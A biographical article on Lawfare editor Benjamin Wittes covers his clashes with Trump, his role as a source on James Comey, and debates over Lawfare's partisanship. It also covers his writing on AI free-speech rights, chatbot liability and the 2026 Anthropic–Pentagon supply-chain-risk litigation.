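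The next morning, MSNBC's *Morning Joe* featured that line, and minutes later Trump tweeted it as proof that the decision was disgraceful. According to Jezebel's *Guess Which Talk Show the President Watched This Morning*, Wittes tweeted back, "For the record, I support the decision." He also told Trump, "You've found the only sentence in it congenial to your views." MPR News' *Fact check* (2017) found that Trump had quoted him accurately but selectively.

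Wittes's reply was an exaggeration. His article also called the missing statute "a pretty big omission", mocked the judges' "arch and clucking dismissals" of the president's claims to deference, and said the statute gave the president sweeping power, all of which a government lawyer could have used. Wittes supported the ruling for a practical reason but thought the underlying case was hard. The statute and the deference that judges usually show presidents on such matters favored Trump, while the "incompetent malevolence" with which he had issued the order counted against him.

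Trump had misrepresented Wittes's view of the ruling, but Wittes's legal criticism of it held up well. In June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a revised version of the ban by five votes to four, relying heavily on the statute that the Ninth Circuit had left out.

### Wittes as a source on James Comey

Trump fired Comey, the FBI director, on 9 May 2017. Two days later the New York Times reported that Trump had asked Comey for a pledge of loyalty at a White House dinner in January, and that Comey had offered only honesty. Comey, a friend of Wittes, had already told him about the request, but Wittes didn't know about the dinner. He later told BuzzFeed, as quoted in The Hill's *Friend*, that until he read the story he hadn't seen what he knew "through the right narrative lens". The morning after the story appeared, he called its author, Michael Schmidt.

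When the Times published the resulting article on 18 May, Wittes identified himself on Lawfare as its principal source and gave his own account. He wrote that Comey had spent months "training" the White House to send its inquiries through the Justice Department. At a reception in January, Comey, who is six feet eight, stood in a blue blazer against blue drapes, hoping Trump would overlook him. Trump called him over and tried to hug him, which disgusted Comey. Another time, Comey delayed a helicopter flight to take a call from Trump that seemed urgent, but Trump only wanted to chat. Comey saw these as attempts to draw him onto Trump's team.

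Wittes wrote that he did not normally discuss friends' confidences with reporters. He made an exception because the loyalty request made the earlier stories seem "more menacing" and he thought the public should know about them. He spoke on the record because Trump was already tweeting about leaks, and he wanted to make clear that Comey had not asked him to talk. He insisted that Schmidt record the interview and give him a copy.

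The recording is good evidence of what Wittes told the Times, but not of what Comey had told him. Wittes had taken no notes. He stressed that "I was not interviewing Comey" and had not asked the questions he would have asked as a journalist. He also filled some gaps by guessing. For example, Comey had seemed wary of Rod Rosenstein, the nominee for deputy attorney general, and Wittes later suspected that Comey had been wondering what loyalty Trump had demanded of Rosenstein.

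PBS NewsHour's *Comey 'disgusted' by Trump hug, considered White House 'not honorable,' friend says* noted that the White House denied Trump had asked for Comey's loyalty. The two sides also disagreed about who had wanted the dinner. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump vs. Comey* (2017), Trump thought Comey had asked for it to keep his job, while the former director of national intelligence remembered Comey saying that Trump had requested it. In June Comey described the loyalty request to the Senate under oath, and the memos he had written at the time, which became public in 2018, supported his testimony. Wittes had therefore reported his friend's account correctly on the main point. But the testimony and memos also came from Comey, so they support Wittes's account less than independent witnesses would.

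Editing a publication that covered the same dispute further complicated Wittes's role as a source. He moved quickly from describing conversations to arguing Comey's case. When the interviewer in PBS NewsHour's *James Comey felt it was his job to protect the FBI* asked why Comey hadn't resigned or raised the alarm, Wittes answered that Comey had probably thought he had the situation under control. He added that Trump had fired Comey because Comey told the truth and Trump couldn't control him. The following April, Wittes (2018) discussed his friend's memoir in Lawfare in *Behind James Comey's 'A Higher Loyalty'*, beginning with their first lunch at the FBI. In September 2025 he wrote a Lawfare column about Comey's indictment.

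Wittes was open about his friendship with Comey, so readers could allow for it. Still, Lawfare's work on Comey was more convincing when it didn't depend on Wittes's memory. After the firing, the White House said the FBI had lost confidence in its director. Lawfare obtained internal FBI emails that gave a different picture, and anyone who doubted Wittes's judgment of Comey could read them. Wittes discussed the emails in NPR's *Emails From Inside The FBI Give Insight To Reaction*.

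### Deference and partisanship

Glenn Greenwald, the lawyer and journalist who published Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, accused Lawfare of a "courtier Beltway mentality". He thought it was devoted to "serving, venerating and justifying the acts of those in power". Emily Bazelon reported his criticism in March 2017, in a generally admiring profile of the site for the New York Times Magazine.

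The founders later conceded some of the facts behind it. In *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021) recalled that Lawfare had spent much of its early life defining and defending a legal settlement over counterterrorism. The settlement allowed the United States to be at war with a terrorist group, fight it outside Afghanistan, and hold its members without treating them as prisoners of war. The writing had "an enthusiastic audience" in the Obama administration, but many advocates and scholars outside government considered the settlement a more palatable version of Bush's policies.

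Lawfare also had admirers with no reason to flatter the government. David Remes, who represented Guantánamo prisoners, told Harvard Law School that the site promoted "a healthy discussion" among people who would otherwise be shooting at one another. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius called it one of the most fair-minded chroniclers of national security. Those are real virtues, but they don't fully answer Greenwald's criticism, because a site can treat its opponents courteously and still side with the government most of the time.

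Lawfare's record under Trump is a better answer to the charge that it exists to justify whatever a president does. On 2 September 2025 the US military killed 11 people on a boat that Trump said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Five days later Wittes published a Lawfare column called "I Never Signed Up for This Kind of Targeted Killing", warning that this was "a profoundly dangerous power for any president to have". With that title he also admitted that he had supported an earlier kind. Lawfare published another column that week titled "Deferring to Lies".

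Greenwald's criticism is harder to dismiss if "those in power" includes the security agencies. Lawfare has taken fellows from the FBI and the National Security Council, and Wittes became the best-known friend of FBI director James Comey. Politico listed Wittes among its 50 influential people of 2017 as "Bard of the Deep State". A Lawfare article about the left's unease with Comey's new popularity cited a headline from the socialist magazine Jacobin, "The FBI Is Not Your Friend". Wittes's defense of the FBI's independence from Trump was consistent with his view of the presidency, but it gave him less reason to dwell on how the bureau used that independence.

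By 2024 some critics had the opposite complaint. *“Reimagining” the Resistance* (Turley, 2024) quotes Samuel Moyn, a law professor at Yale, who wrote that liberals had used the site "to hem in Mr. Trump". Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, saw Trump's reelection as a verdict against lawfare, by which he meant political opponents' abuse of the legal system. The founders had chosen the name for a debate about al Qaeda, but to many readers it now sounded like an admission that the site took part in such abuse.

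In March 2017, Hennessey and Wittes (2017) wrote in *Lawfare Profile in the New York Times Magazine* that Lawfare took no institutional positions and that its writers saw people on the other side of an issue as "interlocutors, not enemies". A year later, in "Boycott the GOP", an essay for The Atlantic, Wittes and his Brookings colleague Jonathan Rauch urged readers to vote against Republicans at every opportunity until the party reformed or collapsed. They argued that nonpartisanship works only when both parties respect democratic rules, and that the Republicans no longer reliably did so because they were enabling Trump.

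Wittes and Rauch wrote that they had avoided partisanship throughout their careers and had never expected to write such an article. The claim was fair in Wittes's case, since *Confirmation Wars* had treated the two parties so evenly that Whelan complained about it. The essay was his own opinion in another magazine, so it did not break Lawfare's rule against institutional positions. But a Republican reader could reasonably wonder how an editor who wanted every Republican to lose would handle a close call.

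Chesney and colleagues maintained that no editorial decision had changed the site's direction. Its writers had followed the news from Guantánamo to Trump, they wrote, and there was "never any shortage" of conservatives among Trump's critics on the site. This explains the change of subject well but is less convincing about the site's reputation, because readers judge a publication partly by its editor, and Wittes had told them how to vote.

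### His work in 2026

Goldsmith and Chesney remain on Lawfare's masthead as founding editors, and Wittes is still editor in chief. Older biographies list a post with NBC and MSNBC, but he said in 2024 that he no longer held it.

Much of his own writing goes into The Situation, his column on the second Trump administration. Lawfare's index lists 20 installments between 15 January and 7 April 2026, a few of them written with colleagues. The installments include two collections of court material with Katherine Pompilio, a dispatch from Kyiv, a defense of grand juries as protecting civil liberties, and two pieces about the AI company Anthropic. In one column he accepted that the Justice Department had the law on its side but criticized it for behaving "with wild impropriety." He had earlier made a similar distinction between the Ninth Circuit's result and its reasoning.

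He also hosts discussions of lawsuits involving the Trump administration. On 10 April 2026, he opened the weekly Lawfare livestream and went through the new rulings with three senior editors. That July, he questioned the trade lawyer Peter Harrell about tariffs and took the administration's side for the sake of argument, asking why Trump couldn't saddle a hundred-year-old statute "like a horse" and ride it into the modern economy.

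The livestreams were still running in December 2026, with one announced for the 4th. In the podcast episode on Hegseth two days earlier, Molly Roberts interviewed Wittes and Orpett, who had written about the failed impeachment articles drafted by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman. She asked them how Massie's draft could have been better.

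## Writing on artificial intelligence

Wittes published "A Machine With First Amendment Rights" in Lawfare on 31 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The day before, at a conference on cybersecurity and journalism, he had heard Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, warn that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits any attempt to regulate content. It struck Wittes that chatbots already have free speech rights "at least in functional terms", as he wrote in the article's opening (reproduced on the blog Centennial Man, 2023).

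He based the argument on ordinary rules of law. A chatbot's text is speech, and the First Amendment protects speech even when it is derivative. Companies have speech rights, as newspaper owners did long before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision on corporate political spending, and they may use machines to exercise them. OpenAI therefore has the same protection as the New York Times Company. It can restrict ChatGPT or shut it down, but the government can intervene only in narrow categories such as defamation, incitement and copyright infringement.

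Strictly speaking, the right to free speech belongs to OpenAI, not ChatGPT. The Weaker Party's *From LawFare* (2023) quotes Wittes as calling this "a distinction without a difference", since the government has to leave the machine's speech alone either way.

He wrote that each step of this argument was settled law but that the conclusion "simply can't be correct". He explained his position to an audience of First Amendment lawyers in *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, a podcast released on 1 November 2024 by FIRE, an American free speech organization. He said that he meant the article to provoke, that its result was "repulsive", and that he expected all nine justices to deny that machines have free speech rights. But he argued that freedom of the press had always meant the freedom to operate a press, as Benjamin Franklin did, and that under existing doctrine this covers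 a company operating a chatbot. When the host reminded him that he had used the word "ineluctably", he answered that courts could still declare that their old doctrine did not apply to AI, and start again.

### Whose speech is it?

The quickest reply came from Alan Rozenshtein (2023), a law professor and fellow Lawfare editor, in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*. He agreed that the First Amendment limits the regulation of chatbots, but thought it mattered a great deal whose rights were at stake. He wanted the law to protect the people who learn from chatbots or use them to write. If courts held that OpenAI itself had a right to free speech, the government would have to justify every rule as an infringement of the company's liberty, even a rule that left users better off. A law requiring chatbots to tell users that they are machines should be fairly easy to defend on Rozenshtein's view, but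 might not be on the view Wittes described.

Peter Salib (2024) went further in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, feared that the best safety laws would fail strict constitutional tests because they have to limit what AI systems produce. He argued that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a chatbot answers a question. Its maker built it to produce almost any statement, including opinions the maker would reject, and can't predict its answers. The user isn't speaking either, because people ask chatbots questions to hear something new. The machine itself has no constitutional rights. And a corporation has speech rights only because the people in it do, so if none of them is speaking, the corporation has no speech right to claim.

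Salib would still give chatbots some protection, because people have an interest in listening to them and writing with them. But the government could restrict what people hear from a chatbot for any "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason, a far easier test than it must meet to restrict a newspaper.

Salib's argument depends on the weak point in Wittes's comparison. Wittes noticed that a newspaper's presses print what people wrote while OpenAI's machine produces its content by itself, but he treated the difference as unimportant. Wittes's article also contains a good answer to Salib, however. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to express bigoted or dangerous things, so people are deciding what their product may output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to carry as protected expression. OpenAI's choice of what to forbid may therefore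 be speech even if a particular poem or answer is not, though that would protect much less than Wittes feared.

Courts have barely begun to answer the question. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss a mother's suit against the companion service Character.AI over her son's suicide. WORLD's *Chatbots have rights?*, an opinion piece hostile to the idea, quotes Conway as saying that the "operative question" was whether the chatbot's output is speech. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that it was, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, which is close to Rozenshtein's position. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

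### Liability and regulation

Wittes wanted the government to regulate AI, regardless of what his article implied about the government's power to do so. When a lawyer at the FIRE event asked how to protect the technology while it developed, he objected that the most valuable companies in the world were building it. He said he was "not at all fussed" if good rules slowed them down.

Wittes suggested that legislation on deepfakes start with the harassment of individuals. He had spent a lot of time studying sextortion, in which someone uses sexual images to blackmail a victim, and he worried more about high schools than about elections. He and Blum had described the same kind of danger in *The Future of Violence*. Laws against harassment and malicious lies already satisfy the First Amendment, whereas a court had just blocked a California law against deepfakes that damage political candidates.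 Kamala Harris, then running for president, also had vast sums to spend on answering a fake video, which a 15-year-old does not. In May 2025, Congress began roughly where he had suggested by making it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI.

Wittes recommended mockery as a response to political fakes. That suits a picture of Donald Trump wading through floodwater with a baby in his arms. It does less for the problem that another guest, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised. He feared that voters who know about deepfakes will stop believing genuine pictures.

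The panel also discussed Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Jain thought it would rarely protect a company whose chatbot made something up, because the chatbot would have helped create the content, but that it might apply when a model repeated its training data. Wittes disagreed with the second point, saying that if a company takes everything he has ever written without asking and its model repeats it, he hasn't submitted that content to anyone. He admitted to a bias, as an editor who guards his writers' rights. One obstacle to his reading is that courts have applied Section 230 to search engines, which copy web pages without asking each author.

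He was less sure what to do when a chatbot invents a damaging story. Fraud depends on intent, and in his view a language model has none. He imagined a user who asks in good faith for the best case that an election was rigged, receives convincing falsehoods and passes them on. Nobody has clearly acted in bad faith, and he said no one had any idea who was responsible. Andy Phillips, a defamation lawyer on the panel, said he would sue the person who spread the falsehood. Wittes asked why a client would settle for suing "a troll in his basement" when the company that generated the material had unlimited money.

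Phillips thought it would be hard to hold the company liable, and the first important case supported his view. ChatGPT had falsely told a reporter that a man named Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, but the reporter had not believed the story or published it. Wittes was worried about a harder case, in which people believe what a chatbot says.

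Wittes had no objection in principle to watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated material, but thought a mandate might be "a fool's errand". Much of the software is open source, so anyone could copy a system and leave the watermark out. He compared such a mandate to the 1988 law protecting video rental records, which he said had never had any application. The comparison was a poor one, though his point about open-source models doesn't depend on it. People have used that law for years to sue streaming services and websites, and Netflix agreed to pay $9 million in one such case in 2012.

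### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2024 Wittes found it upsetting that, without a change in doctrine, an AI company would be its own regulator. In 2026 he defended a company's right to set rules for its product. The positions are compatible because in the 2026 case the government was a customer and could buy from someone else.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable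 enough for such warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Both bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product endangers federal systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and Washington,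 because under one of the laws only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges.

Wittes wrote about the dispute three times in The Situation in March. On 2 March, he and Rozenshtein compared the attack on Anthropic to the administration's attacks on Harvard, National Public Radio and several law firms. They argued that the government couldn't call a product dangerous while trying to buy it on better terms, and that no statute allowed it to forbid others to deal with the company. If Anthropic sued, they wrote, readers should "expect it to prevail". But they saw that the government could do damage without winning, by frightening investors and customers. OpenAI had already signed its own agreement, with safeguards they dismissed as "a restatement of the status quo with better PR". They thought no other leading AI company was likely to fight if Anthropic gave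 in.

One of their reasons for optimism was a report that the Justice Department would drop its appeals in the law firm cases, but by the end of the month Wittes was writing about "the law firm cases the administration insists on appealing".

Wittes's 10 March column offered Anthropic some friendly advice. He still called the government's conduct "a gross abuse", but he doubted that the company's restrictions were clear enough to explain to a judge. The restriction on weapons seemed largely hypothetical, because Amodei objected only to fully autonomous weapons running on current technology, and the military didn't use any. Even so, Wittes asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help an automated system shoot down drones, whose falling debris regularly kills people.

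He found "mass surveillance" a bigger problem, because American law doesn't use the term. Filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon is mass surveillance and is legal, but intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants is illegal. A ban on only unlawful surveillance would add nothing to the Pentagon's offer of "all lawful uses". Wittes considered letting Claude take part only in programs that Congress had authorized by statute, but the main statute deals with communications and doesn't cover satellite images, bank records or DNA databases.

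He proposed that the ban apply to covert, bulk collection of data on Americans without a warrant or similar legal process, regardless of the type of data or whether the collection was lawful. It would not apply to open collection for purposes such as tracking disease, or to the analysis of data the government already had.

Wittes's rule is much clearer than Anthropic's wording, but it makes a large exception for analysis, and language models are especially useful for analyzing existing records. Under the rule, an agency could gather location records on millions of Americans by other means and then ask Claude to work out who had attended a protest. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's concern that AI changes what surveillance can do. Wittes thought Anthropic should not try to regulate how the government handles data it has lawfully acquired. His position is reasonable, but accepting it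 would mean giving up a good part of what the company was trying to protect.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government. Wittes was delighted and unsurprised. The next day he wrote that the government would not prevail, "not even before a conservative Supreme Court", and asked why it had picked such a fight. He didn't believe that it had a secret drone or spying program that needed Claude. He also didn't believe that it was defending military control over operations, since it could have quietly switched to another supplier. He concluded that its purpose was dominance. He listed others who had defied the administration, including Harvard, Comey and a man who threw a sandwich, and wrote that, in the administration's view, Anthropic had to be crushed because it "didn't submit".

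### The government's case and the rulings

The government's explanation rests largely on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives his reasons as the appeals court described them. Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses, and it could "alter system guardrails and model weights", the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

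The Pentagon's contractors had built Claude into their own products, so it could not have removed the model from military systems only by ending its own contract. This partly answers Wittes's question about why the Pentagon didn't just walk away, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", which it tied to the company's criticism in the press. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating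 Claude as essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating afterwards.

The D.C. Circuit had taken a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin thought this couldn't justify singling out Anthropic, because its competitors' models are black boxes too.

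On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read the 2018 law behind this designation to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motives. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch didn't help its case, because the military would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

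Judge Karen Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Wittes wrote in March that he had trouble imagining other courts disagreeing with Lin. He treated the affair as one simple set of facts, but it involved several government actions under different laws. His argument is strongest against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both of which Lin blocked, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) noted. It is weaker against a decision about what goes into the Pentagon's own systems, where judges usually defer to the military. The majority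 said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law she applied. Wittes and Rozenshtein were right about the harm to business, at least by Anthropic's account of losses in the billions of dollars.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and only one of the two designations remained in force. That day, Samuel Morse predicted in Lawfare that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

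### Lawfare's AI coverage

Lawfare divides its work on AI between legal scholars and court reporters. In 2025, Rozenshtein, its research director, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, began hosting Scaling Laws, its podcast on AI law and policy. Roger Parloff (2026) live-blogged the July hearing before Lin in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Rozenshtein also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, eleven days after he and Wittes urged the company to fight. As with Wittes and Comey, a Lawfare editor took part in a dispute that Lawfare was covering.
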